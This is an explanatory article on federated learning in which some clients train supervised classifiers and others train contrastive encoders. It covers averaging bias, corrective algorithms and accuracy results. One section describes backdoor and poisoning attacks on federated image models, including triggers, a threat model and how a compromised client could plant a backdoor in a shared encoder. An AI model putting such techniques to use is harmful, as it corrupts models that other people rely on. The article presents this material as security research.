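# Backdoor and poisoning attacks in federated learning when clients train on different objectives

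## What does it mean for clients to train on different objectives, and what is a backdoor in such a system?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with its owners. The owners, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which merges the copies into a new shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) named the approach and introduced its standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg).

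Clients usually all minimise the same loss function, which measures a model's error during training, but they do not have to. Suppose several hospitals want a shared model for reading chest X-rays. Some have images labelled with diagnoses and can train a classifier. Others have only the images, so they can train a model to extract useful features but not to name a disease. A federation that admits both is a mixed federation, and its server averages models trained for different goals. The server also cannot see how a client trained its model, so a dishonest client can add hidden behaviour to the shared model.

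### One round of FedAvg

Let client $k$ hold $n_k$ training examples, and let $w_t$ be the weights of the shared model at the start of round $t$.

1. The server picks a random subset $S_t$ of the clients and sends each of them $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client trains its copy by gradient descent. For every small batch $b$ of its data it replaces $w$ with $w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$, where $\ell$ is its loss and $\eta$ the step size. It usually makes several passes over its data.
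3. The client sends its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$ to the server.
4. The server takes an average, weighted by the number of examples:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

A hospital with 900 images therefore counts nine times as much as one with 100. Since the weights in the average sum to one, the server gets the same result by averaging the client updates, defined as the differences $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, and adding that average to $w_t$.

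McMahan and colleagues warned that averaging two neural networks could, in general, give an arbitrarily bad network. They trained two digit classifiers on separate sets of 600 images. The average performed badly when the two started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either classifier alone. FedAvg relies on this second case, because all clients begin a round from the same weights, $w_t$. But both classifiers in that test minimised the same loss on similar data.

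### Encoder, head and two kinds of loss

An image classifier has two parts, an encoder and a head. The encoder $f$ turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers $h = f(x)$, the features of $x$. ResNet-50, a common image network, produces 2,048 features. The head is much smaller, often a single linear layer, and turns the features into a score $a_c$ for each class $c$.

A client with labels normally trains the two parts together by minimising cross-entropy. It first converts the scores to probabilities, then takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class $y$:

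$$\ell_{\text{CE}}(x, y) = -\log \frac{\exp(a_y)}{\sum_c \exp(a_c)}$$

If the model gives the right class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11; if it gives a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.30. The gradient passes back through the head into the encoder, so the encoder learns whatever features help separate the labelled classes.

Without labels there is no $y$, and the training signal has to come from the images themselves. Contrastive learning gets it by making two altered views of each image. In SimCLR, the method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, the alterations are random crops, colour changes and blur. A batch of $N$ images gives $2N$ views. Two views $i$ and $j$ of one image form a positive pair, and the views of all other images serve as negatives. A small projection head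 maps the features of each view to a vector $z$, and the loss for the pair is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\text{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the most similar negatives dominate the sum. An encoder that gives every view the same vector has a loss of $\log(2N-1)$, or about 6.2 for a batch of 256 images. The loss falls as the vectors for the two views of one image move closer together and the vectors for other views move away.

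This is a form of the InfoNCE loss. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced the name, describes it as the cross-entropy of picking the positive sample out of a set. The two losses therefore have nearly the same formula but differ in what counts as a correct answer. Two X-rays from different patients with pneumonia belong to the same class for a client that trains with cross-entropy, but a contrastive client treats them as negatives and learns to push them apart.

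Some methods don't use negative examples. In BYOL (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020, *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*), one network learns to predict the features that a second network produces from another view of the same image. The second network's weights are a slow-moving average of the first's.

SimCLR and BYOL both keep only the encoder after training. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes the usual next step as either fine-tuning the encoder or training a light prediction head on whatever labels are available. Because an encoder alone makes no predictions, researchers assess it by freezing it, training a linear classifier on its features using labelled examples, and reporting that classifier's test accuracy. This is called linear evaluation or linear probing. Grill and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 encoder with BYOL on pooled data, without federation, and measured 74.3% on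 ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network with random weights scored 1.4% on the same test, so nearly all of the 74.3% reflects what the encoder learned.

### How clients can differ

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Communication-Efficient and Privacy-Preserving Federated Representation Learning*, wrote the goal of a federation in a form that keeps two kinds of difference apart:

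$$\min_w \sum_k p_k\, L_k(w), \qquad L_k(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_k}\left[\, l_k(x; w) \,\right]$$

Client $k$ has an importance $p_k$, a data distribution $\mathcal{D}_k$ and a training loss $l_k$. Data heterogeneity means that the $\mathcal{D}_k$ differ between clients, and objective heterogeneity means that the $l_k$ are different kinds of loss. Shi and colleagues allowed for both in the formula but gave every client the same contrastive loss in their main experiments.

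Data heterogeneity, also called non-IID data, takes several forms. *Similarity-Aware Personalized Federated Learning in Heterogeneous Environments* (2026) gives the example of handwritten numbers. One client may hold mostly sevens and another mostly twos, or both may hold the same mix of digits in different handwriting. Differences in objective are a separate matter, because they can arise even when the inputs are identical. Suppose two hospitals hold the same X-rays, but only one has the diagnoses. That hospital minimises cross-entropy and the other minimises a contrastive loss, and weights that suit one loss will not generally suit the other. Shuffling data among clients would remove data heterogeneity, if privacy allowed it, but it would not resolve the difference between these hospitals' objectives.

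Clients can also run different networks. *Dual-Distilled Heterogeneous Federated Learning with Adaptive Margins for Trainable Global Prototypes* (2025) treats this as a separate problem that methods for uneven data do not solve. One cause is hardware. *Capacity Confounds and Coverage Guarantees in Adaptive Sub-model Federated Learning* (2026) studies schemes in which weaker devices train a smaller part of the shared model. Objective heterogeneity can occur without these differences, since clients can train the same encoder architecture for different objectives.

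Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Training of Federated Models with Extremely Label Deficiency*, set out the case of interest formally. $M$ clients have labels for all their data, $T$ clients have none, and the shared model has to serve both:

$$\min_w \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \beta_m J_m(w) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta_t J_t(w)$$

The $\beta$ terms are the clients' weights. $J_m$ is cross-entropy, while $J_t$ compares an image with a transformed copy of itself and uses no label. Gradients computed under the two losses did not align well, a problem called gradient conflict. A client without labels can instead use the current model to predict labels and then train on the confident predictions. Its loss is then a form of cross-entropy again, so a federation in which every unlabelled client does this is not mixed in the sense used here.

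Mixed federations arise because labels are hard to get and unevenly spread. The first applications avoided this problem. For example, a phone keyboard that learns to predict the next word gets its labels from what the user types. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Utilizing Unlabeled Data in Federated Learning*, pointed out that this is unusual. People will not label thousands of their own photos, and few could label the heart rhythms or sleep patterns that their watches record. Hospitals and banks need experts to label their records, and can often afford to label only a small share. The privacy rules that led these organizations to federated learning also forbid them from sending the work to outside contractors.

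### Simulating uneven data

Most standard datasets come as a single pool, so researchers have to divide them among simulated clients. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that the choice of split directly determines how similar the client updates are and how fast the model reaches a target accuracy. In the Dirichlet split, a common choice, the experimenter draws each client's class proportions at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. The parameter $\alpha$ controls how uneven the shares are.

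Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, varied $\alpha$ across its full range on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients holding 500 images each. As $\alpha$ grows very large, every client gets the same mix of classes, and as it approaches zero, each client holds a single class. In the most skewed settings, FedAvg reached an accuracy of only 30.1%, and a change to the server's update rule raised it to 76.9%. All clients trained with labels, so the uneven data lowered accuracy even though the clients shared an objective.

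Values of $\alpha$ from different papers are not always comparable. Hsu and colleagues multiply $\alpha$ by a list of class shares that sum to one, while *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) multiplies it by a list of ones. With ten classes, the latter paper's setting of 0.5 therefore corresponds to 5 in Hsu and colleagues' convention. When $\alpha$ multiplies a list of ones, the share of a class that averages 10% of the data has a standard deviation across clients of about 12 percentage points at $\alpha = 0.5$, 21 at 0.1 and 1 at 100.

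An experiment by Shi and colleagues shows why it matters which accuracy a paper reports. They split CIFAR-10 among six clients and let each train alone, once with labels and once with SimCLR. As $\alpha$ fell from 100 to 0.01, the average accuracy of the supervised classifiers dropped from 73.0% to 18.5%. Linear evaluation of the same networks' encoders gave a smaller drop, from 73.5% to 38.6%, so part of the damage was in the heads. The SimCLR encoders went from 72.8% to 66.7%. The two kinds of client responded very differently to skew, but each run used a single objective and no averaging, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a server averages them.

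A Dirichlet split changes only the mix of classes across clients. To simulate a mixed federation, the experimenter must also decide which clients lose their labels, and a client that loses them may be the only one with many examples of some class.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means corrupting training data or model updates to change what the shared model learns. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, sorts such attacks by their aim. An untargeted attack, which NIST calls availability poisoning, makes the model worse overall. Operators can usually detect it by monitoring the model's accuracy, and in federated learning the attacker tends to need control of a large share of the clients.

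A backdoor makes a model misbehave when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, but doesn't affect its performance on other inputs. The trigger can also be a feature that occurs naturally, so nobody has to edit the image. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes an image classifier that labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird.

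Two numbers measure the result. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs $\tilde{D}$ to which the model $g$ gives the attacker's chosen output $t$:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{x \in \tilde{D} : g(x) = t\}|}{|\tilde{D}|}$$

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, observe that most attacks count as successful only if both ASR and clean accuracy are high, and that most defences try to lower ASR without reducing clean accuracy. If $\tilde{D}$ includes images that really do belong to class $t$, a model with no backdoor and ten equally common classes already has an ASR of about 10%. An encoder outputs features rather than classes, so the ASR of a backdoor in an encoder can't be measured until someone attaches a classification head.

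An attacker can poison a federated model in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker alters the examples on a client and lets training run as normal. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the training procedure or edits the weights before sending them. Model poisoning is much stronger, because averaging dilutes any single update and an attacker who can edit weights can enlarge its update to compensate. Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared the two on a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, all training the same kind of predictor. For the backdoor to work half the time, model poisoning needed 8 compromised participants and data poisoning needed 400.

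Their threat model has become the usual one. The attacker fully controls one or a few clients, such as phones infected with malware. It chooses their data, loss function and training settings, can rewrite the weights they send, and can change its approach from round to round. It sees the shared model whenever the server selects one of its clients. The server is honest, and the attacker does not control its averaging rule or how honest clients train. *Get Rid Of Your Trail* (2023) states explicitly that the attacker also has no access to honest clients' data or individual updates.

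This threat model predates mixed federations but also applies to them. Since no one verifies how a client trained, a compromised client need not minimise the loss the federation assigned to it. A phone that is supposed to run SimCLR can instead train on a loss the attacker designed, with labels the attacker made up. The attacker is still limited by which part of the model the client may send. Where clients without labels contribute only an encoder, an attacker on such a client has to plant the backdoor in the encoder's features.

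## Why does averaging models trained on different objectives change what the federation learns?

FedAvg is meant to minimise the weighted average of the clients' losses. It does this when clients take one local step per round, because averaging their gradients gives the gradient of the average loss. But clients usually take many steps between averages to save communication, and each step after the first starts from weights specific to that client. The shared model can then converge to a point that minimises a different combination of the losses. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) named this problem objective inconsistency in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*.

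### A two-client example

Suppose the model is a single number $w$. Client A minimises $\tfrac12 w^2$, which has gradient $w$ and is lowest at 0. Client B minimises $2(w-1)^2$, which has gradient $4(w-1)$ and is lowest at 1. The clients have equal weight, so the average loss is lowest where their gradients sum to zero. Solving $w + 4(w-1) = 0$ gives $w = 0.8$.

Now let both clients take $K$ local steps per round with step size 0.1. Each step takes client A from $w$ to $0.9w$. Each step of client B multiplies its distance from 1 by 0.6. If a round starts at $w_t$, client A ends it at $0.9^K w_t$ and client B at $1 - 0.6^K(1 - w_t)$. The server averages the two:

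$$w_{t+1} = \tfrac12\left[\,0.9^K w_t + 1 - 0.6^K (1 - w_t)\,\right]$$

Training settles where a round changes nothing. Setting $w_{t+1} = w_t = w^*$ and solving gives

$$w^* = \frac{1 - 0.6^K}{(1 - 0.9^K) + (1 - 0.6^K)}$$

| Local steps per round | Settles at | Average loss | Client A's loss | Client B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.080 |
| 5 | 0.693 | 0.214 | 0.240 | 0.189 |
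| 10 | 0.604 | 0.248 | 0.182 | 0.313 |
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.125 | 0.500 |

Client B loses influence because its steeper loss brings it close to its own minimum sooner. After ten steps it has covered 99% of the distance and almost stopped moving, while client A has covered 65% of the distance to its own minimum and is still moving. The server receives only the total distance each client moved, so B's steeper loss no longer gives it more influence on the average. With unlimited local steps, each client reaches its own minimum and the server averages 0 and 1. *FedMGDA+* (Hu, Shaloudegi and colleagues, 2020) describes the same limit for any number of clients.

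Charles and Konečný (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, derived the general rule for quadratic losses. FedAvg behaves like gradient descent on a surrogate loss that changes a client's curvature from $a$ to $(1-(1-\gamma a)^K)/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the step size and $K$ is the number of local steps. With ten local steps, the curvatures 1 and 4 in the example become 6.5 and 9.9, so client B's pull is 1.5 times as strong as A's rather than four times.

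Charles and Konečný argue that this is a trade-off rather than a failure. The surrogate loss is easier to minimise, so training needs fewer rounds but ends at a less accurate point. In the example, each round closes 25% of the remaining distance to the settling point with one local step and 82% with ten. A smaller step size restores accuracy but slows training. With a step size of 0.01 and ten local steps, training settles at 0.778 but closes only 22% of the distance per round. The proof covers only quadratic losses, although they also observed the trade-off when training on non-convex ones.

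The clients' losses in the example differ in both their curvature and the location of their minima. Cross-entropy and a contrastive loss are unlikely to have the same curvature in the encoder's weights, so we should expect this bias in a mixed federation even if all clients hold the same images and take the same number of steps.

### What normalised averaging corrects

Wang and colleagues studied a different source of bias, which is that clients often take different numbers of steps. A client that makes $E$ passes over $n_i$ examples in batches of size $B$ takes about $E n_i / B$ steps. To isolate the effect, they gave every client a loss with the same curvature but its own minimum $e_i$. If client $i$ takes $K_i$ steps and the step size is small enough, FedAvg converges to

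$$\frac{\sum_i K_i e_i}{\sum_i K_i}$$

Two clients with minima at 0 and 1 that take 30 and 10 steps therefore settle at 0.25 instead of 0.5.

When the clients also have weights $p_i$ based on their data, the effective weight of client $i$ becomes $\tilde p_i = p_i K_i / \sum_j p_j K_j$. This counts a client's size twice. If a hospital with 900 images and one with 100 make the same number of passes, the larger one also takes nine times as many steps, so it counts 81 times as much instead of nine. In a mixed federation, differences in batch size could also skew the weights. Contrastive clients have a reason to use large batches because they draw their negatives from the batch. With equal amounts of data, a supervised client using batches of 32 would take 16 times as many steps per pass as a contrastive client using batches of 512.

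More rounds don't remove the resulting error. Wang and colleagues proved that the squared gradient of the intended loss can stay at a level proportional to $\chi^2 \kappa^2$, where

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(p_i - \tilde p_i)^2}{\tilde p_i}$$

measures how far the effective weights are from the intended ones, and $\kappa^2$ measures how much the clients' gradients can disagree even where their average is zero. Similar data would bring $\kappa$ close to zero if all clients shared a loss, but not in a mixed federation.

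Their remedy, FedNova, makes $\chi^2$ zero. The server divides each client's update $\Delta_i$ by the number of steps behind it before averaging, then multiplies the result by a common number of steps $K_{\text{eff}}$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + K_{\text{eff}} \sum_i p_i \frac{\Delta_i}{K_i}$$

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 16 clients, which all had labels but very uneven classes and took between 16 and 408 steps per round. After 100 rounds, it reached 66.3% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for FedAvg. When clients used momentum, it reached 73.3%, compared with 65.3% for FedAvg.

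FedNova doesn't change the result in the two-client example. Both clients take ten steps, so dividing by ten and multiplying by ten cancel out, and the model still settles at 0.604. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees convergence to the right point for a step size that shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows. The bias from curvature goes to zero as the step size does, but it remains at any fixed step size.

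FedNova also doesn't correct for lost messages. In *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling*, Weng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed that a client whose uploads often fail loses weight in proportion to those failures, and dividing by the number of steps can't restore it.

SCAFFOLD, another federated algorithm, does help with curvature. Each client corrects its local steps by the difference between the average gradient and its own gradient from the previous round. At $w = 0.8$ the two clients' gradients are 0.8 and −0.8, and the correction cancels both, so neither client moves however many steps it takes. SCAFFOLD requires twice the communication, however. More recently, *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) proved that local steps can reduce the communication that training needs. But these methods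 all assume that the goal is a weighted sum of client losses, and contrastive learning doesn't fit that form.

### The negative pairs that no client sees

A contrastive loss compares images with one another. If the images sit on different clients, nobody makes the comparison. Jing, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *FedSC*, analysed this problem for federations in which every client is self-supervised. They used the spectral contrastive loss, which resembles SimCLR's but has a simpler form. For a feature vector $z$, a second view $z^+$ of the same image, and a view $z^-$ drawn from anywhere in the dataset, it is

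$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[z^\top z^+\right] + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\left[(z^\top z^-)^2\right]$$

The first term covers the positive pairs and the second the negative pairs.

Suppose one client holds only images of cats and another holds the same number of images of dogs. Consider two encoders that both map every cat to (1, 0). The first also maps every dog to (1, 0), while the second maps every dog to (0, 1). The second is better because it separates cats from dogs. Each client's own loss is −0.5 under either encoder, because each client only compares its own images with each other. On the pooled data, the loss is −0.5 for the first encoder and −0.75 for the second. FedAvg minimises the sum of the local losses, which is the same for both encoders, so it does not favour the better one.

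Jing and colleagues made the gap exact by rewriting the loss in terms of the correlation matrix $R = \mathbb{E}[z z^\top]$. The second term equals $\tfrac12 \lVert R \rVert_F^2$, half the sum of the squared entries of $R$. If client $i$ holds a share $p_i$ of the data and has correlation matrix $R_i$, the pooled data has $R = \sum_i p_i R_i$, and

$$\lVert R \rVert_F^2 = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, p_j\, \text{Tr}(R_i R_j)$$

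The terms with $i \neq j$ are the comparisons between clients. With ten clients of equal size, they make up 90% of all pairs, and FedAvg leaves them out. This would not matter if all clients had the same correlation matrix, because comparisons within a client could then replace those between clients. The form of the loss therefore causes the error, which grows with data heterogeneity.

Their correction, FedSC, has clients share these matrices. At the start of a round each client computes $R_i$ with the current shared model, adds random noise for privacy, and sends it to the server. The server sends back the combined matrix, from which each client works out $\bar R_{-i}$, the average over everyone else. It then minimises

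$$L_i = -\text{Tr}(R_i^+) + \tfrac12\, p_i \lVert R_i \rVert_F^2 + (1 - p_i)\, \text{Tr}(R_i \bar R_{-i})$$

where $R_i^+$ is the correlation between two views of the same image. The last term restores the missing comparisons. The client treats $\bar R_{-i}$ as a constant, and as long as it is up to date, the weighted sum of the clients' gradients equals the gradient of the pooled loss. The extra communication is small. With 512 features the matrix has about 260,000 entries, roughly a quarter of the size of the predictor network that BYOL-type methods have to send.

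With $T$ rounds, the average squared gradient of the pooled loss falls at a rate close to $1/\sqrt{T}$, but only down to a floor of order

$$\frac{1}{V} + \max_i \frac{n_i/B - 1}{n_i - 1} + H^2 \sigma^2$$

Here $V$ is the number of views per image, $B$ the batch size, $H$ the number of features and $\sigma$ the scale of the privacy noise. The floor disappears only when views are unlimited, each batch contains a client's whole dataset, and there is no noise. FedAvg has an additional constant floor that larger batches and more views cannot lower.

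In practice, the correction closed only part of the gap between federated training and training on pooled data. Jing and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among ten clients, each holding a single class, and measured accuracy by linear evaluation. FedAvg with the spectral loss reached 77.8% and FedSC 80.1%, while training on pooled data reached 90.2%. The benefit was much larger on CIFAR-100 when only 4 of 20 clients took part in each round, with accuracy rising from 43.0% to 56.6%. Missing pairs therefore cause some of the error, but most of the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 must have other causes.

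The correction also depends on the choice of loss. With the spectral loss, one correlation matrix summarises all the information a client needs about other clients' images. SimCLR puts the similarities inside exponentials and a logarithm, so no single correlation matrix is enough. BYOL doesn't use negative pairs, so it has none to lose, but it did worse than the spectral loss under FedAvg in the same CIFAR-10 test, at 68.1%. In a mixed federation, clients with labelled data could also share correlation matrices, since computing one doesn't require labels, but Jing and colleagues did not test this.

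### Keeping the losses separate

Even with perfect optimisation, the average of two different kinds of loss is an arbitrary target, because it depends on how each loss is scaled. In the two-client example, multiplying client B's loss by one half moves the minimum of the average from 0.8 to 0.67, even though the same model still suits B best. A cross-entropy loss and a contrastive loss have no common unit, so someone has to decide how to weight them.

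Multi-objective optimisation postpones that decision by keeping the losses in a list instead of adding them up. *Federated Multi-Objective Learning* brought this idea to federations whose clients have different sets of objectives. A table of zeros and ones records which client has which objective. For a mixed federation, the table would have two rows, one for cross-entropy and one for the contrastive loss, and each client would have a one in only one of them. The loss $f_s$ for objective $s$ is the average over the clients that have it.

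A model is Pareto optimal if no other model does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. Finding such a model is NP-hard in general for neural networks and other non-convex problems, so the theory settles for Pareto stationarity. A model is Pareto stationary if no small change to its weights would lower every loss at once. Askin, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Communication-Efficient Multi-Objective Optimization*, give an equivalent condition: there are weights $\lambda_s \geq 0$, summing to one, such that

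$$\sum_s \lambda_s \nabla f_s(w) = 0$$

With two objectives, this means that either the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero.

The algorithm in *Federated Multi-Objective Learning*, called FMGDA, searches for such a point as follows.

1. Each client trains a separate copy of the model for each of its objectives and sends one update per objective.
2. The server averages the updates for each objective over the clients that have it.
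3. The server finds the weights $\lambda_s$ that make the combined update as short as possible, and moves the model along that combination.

If the combined gradient is not zero, a small enough step along it lowers every loss. The squared length of the combined update shrinks at a rate of $1/T$ with exact gradients and $1/\sqrt{T}$ with mini-batches (FSMGDA), which match the usual rates for a single objective. The experiments used supervised tasks, such as reading two overlapping digits in one image. On that task, with uneven data, the first digit's loss reached 0.01 after 96 rounds with one local step per round and after 6 rounds with twenty local steps.

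Askin and colleagues object that sending one update per objective requires a lot of communication and that the separately trained copies drift apart. The extra communication matters less in a mixed federation, where each client has only one objective and sends one update anyway. Later work still measures convergence by Pareto stationarity, including *A Momentum-Based Variance-Reduced Algorithm for Federated Multiobjective Optimization* (2026) and *FedCARE* (2026), which applies the framework to healthcare.

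Pareto stationarity is a weak guarantee, as the two-client example shows. The gradients $w$ and $4(w-1)$ have opposite signs between 0 and 1, so every point in that range is Pareto stationary, including both ends. This includes $w = 0$, where client A has a perfect model and client B has a loss of 2. The point the algorithm reaches depends on where it starts. With one exact local step per round and a step size of 0.1, a run from $w = 2$ ends at 1, a run from −1 ends at 0, and a run that starts between 0 and 1 never moves. The survey *Multi-objective methods in Federated Learning* (2025) describes the result of such methods as an arbitrary Pareto-stationary solution.

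Averaging within each objective weakens the promise further. Suppose ten hospitals train with labels, and an update lowers the loss by 0.5 at nine of them and raises it by 1 at the tenth. The average loss falls by 0.35, so the update counts as progress. Rao, Li and colleagues (2025) criticise the framework for this reason in *Federated Multi-Objective Learning with Controlled Pareto Frontiers* and propose conditions that apply to each client.

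Hu and colleagues had earlier treated each client's loss as a separate objective, so that a small step can't increase the loss of any client in the round. This guarantee is weak when training starts from random weights. The method also lets one malicious client stop training by sending an update that exactly opposes the others' combined direction. Hu and colleagues limit this by capping how far each client's weight in the average can move from a preset value, but rules that limit a client's influence also cause problems when honest clients disagree.

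Anyone who cares about the balance between objectives has to specify it. Askin and colleagues offer a variant of their algorithm that aims for a chosen ratio between the final losses. This reintroduces the decision about how to compare the two losses, but makes it explicit.

### Which assumptions fail when some clients have no head

The theory above defines every client's loss on the same shared parameters. Let $u$ be the encoder's weights and $v$ the head's. We can still write an unlabelled client's loss as $L(u, v)$, but it doesn't depend on $v$, so several results no longer hold.

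Strong convexity requires a loss to curve upwards in every direction, but the unlabelled clients' loss is flat in every direction that changes only the head. The fastest rates in *Federated Multi-Objective Learning* therefore don't apply, because they rely on strong convexity, and neither does the analysis by Charles and Konečný, which needs positive curvature at every client. This matters little in practice, since neural networks don't satisfy strong convexity anyway.

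A more serious problem is that the model can be Pareto stationary before its classification head is trained. Suppose the encoder has reached a minimum of the contrastive loss while the head still has random weights. The contrastive gradient is zero, so no change lowers both losses. FMGDA would put all its weight on the contrastive objective and stop, leaving the head untrained. The model is not Pareto optimal, because training the head would lower the cross-entropy loss without raising the contrastive loss. The obvious fix is to update the head with cross-entropy alone and look for a common descent direction only in the encoder.

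With plain averaging, the server must also decide whether to count clients that lack a head as sending no change or to leave them out. If 2 of 10 equally weighted clients have the head, counting the other eight makes the head move a fifth as fast as averaging only the two. With one local step per round, both rules have the same stationary points, because leaving the eight out only increases the head's step size.

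Self-supervised losses break two other assumptions. The first, made by Wang and colleagues and in the analysis of FSMGDA, is that a mini-batch gradient equals the true gradient on average. Jing and colleagues point out that this is false for contrastive losses, even without federation, because such a loss is not a sum over single images. Defining a client's loss as the expected loss for its particular batch size would remove the bias, but two contrastive clients with different batch sizes would then be minimising different losses. The second and more basic assumption is that each client has a fixed loss. BYOL violates this because its second network, and with it the client's training target, changes during training.

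## How much accuracy do mixed federations lose in practice, and what restores it?

When six of ten clients have no labels and drop out, accuracy on standard image tests falls by roughly 16 to 31 percentage points. In the most direct comparison, having those clients train without labels recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Most of the drop seems to come from the missing labels. Conflict between the clients' objectives probably adds to the drop, but the published experiments don't isolate how much.

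### When two losses pull in different directions

Zhang and colleagues looked for this conflict in the gradients of the two losses. They call two gradients conflicting if their cosine similarity is negative, so a small step to lower one loss raises the other. Suppose the gradients are (3, 1) and (−1, 1). Their average is (1, 1), and a small step against it lowers the first loss but leaves the second almost unchanged. Doubling the first loss changes the average to (2.5, 1.5), and a small step against that average raises the second loss. Averaging therefore tends to favor the loss with the larger gradients, whether or not it matters more.

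Gradient conflict differs from client drift, in which uneven data pulls the clients' models apart during local training. Two supervised clients with different classes can drift apart even though they minimise the same kind of loss, while cross-entropy and a contrastive loss can conflict on a single image. Gradient conflict also differs from objective inconsistency, since it can occur when clients take only one local step. Zhang and colleagues note that drift and conflict often occur together, and that differences in both samples and objectives can contribute to the conflict, but their measurements don't separate the two contributions.

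Their remedy, Twin-sight, avoids averaging models trained on different kinds of loss. Every client trains two networks, one supervised and one self-supervised, and minimises

$$\ell_s + \lambda_u\, \ell_u + \lambda_d \left\lVert Z_s Z_s^\top - Z_u Z_u^\top \right\rVert^2$$

The self-supervised loss $\ell_u$ is the same SimCLR loss on every client. The supervised loss $\ell_s$ is cross-entropy. Clients without labels compute it using the supervised network's confident predictions, known as pseudo-labels. In the last term, $Z_s$ and $Z_u$ hold the two networks' features for a batch, with one row per image, so each product contains the similarity between every pair of images. The term trains the networks to match these similarities without requiring them to produce the same features.

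The server averages the supervised networks with each other and the self-supervised networks with each other. This splits a mixed federation into two that each have nearly a single objective, but it requires extra memory and communication for the second network. The server also has to rely on pseudo-labels that it can't inspect.

### Do unlabelled clients help?

Zhang and colleagues split each dataset among ten clients with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, so most clients held only a few classes. Four clients had labels. The table gives percentage accuracy after 500 rounds. The figures for ten labelled clients come from one run, and the others are averages of three. In the fourth column, the unlabelled clients minimise a consistency loss that compares predictions for altered copies of an image. In the fifth, they use FixMatch. When the model confidently predicts a label for a lightly altered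 image, FixMatch trains it to give a heavily altered copy the same label.

| Dataset | Ten labelled | Four labelled only | Four labelled, six with consistency loss | Four labelled, six with FixMatch | Twin-sight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 82.8 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 63.9 | 70.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.5 | 48.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.3 | 56.4 | 53.7 | 56.3 | 63.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.0 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 78.9 |

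With a single shared model, adding the unlabelled clients raised accuracy slightly on CIFAR-10, made almost no difference on CIFAR-100 and appears to have lowered it on Fashion-MNIST. Results on Fashion-MNIST varied by three or four points between runs, so the size of that loss is uncertain. Twin-sight was more accurate than training on the four labelled clients alone on every dataset. It recovered 44% of the gap to full labelling on CIFAR-10 but only 13% on CIFAR-100. Removing the conflict may not account for all of the gain, because Twin-sight also gives the labelled clients a second network and self-supervised training.

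Higher final accuracy did not always come with faster training. In one run on CIFAR-10, the four labelled clients took 295 rounds to reach 61.6% accuracy, while Twin-sight took 115. On SVHN, the labelled clients reached their final accuracy in 70 rounds. Twin-sight took 125 rounds to reach that accuracy but finished 12 points higher.

In a CIFAR-10 test with 50 clients, of which 20 had labels and five took part in each round, FedAvg on the labelled clients scored 16.3% and Twin-sight scored 62.2%. Guessing gives 10%, so the FedAvg baseline may not have finished training. FedProx, a variant of FedAvg that penalises clients for moving far from the shared model, reached 32.3% with the same labelled clients.

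Greater skew reduces accuracy much more when labels are scarce. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 7 points with ten labelled clients and by 26 with four. Twin-sight also lost 26 points on CIFAR-10, while RSCFed, an earlier method, lost 22, although Zhang and colleagues write that Twin-sight declined more slowly than other methods. Twin-sight still had the highest accuracy of the methods with unlabelled clients, at 43.8%.

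### Missing labels or clashing objectives?

Accuracy is 16 to 31 points lower with four labelled clients than with ten. Every client in both runs minimises cross-entropy, so this gap comes from losing six clients' labelled images, not from a difference in objectives. The four-client accuracy is the baseline for measuring whether the unlabelled clients in a mixed federation raise or lower it.

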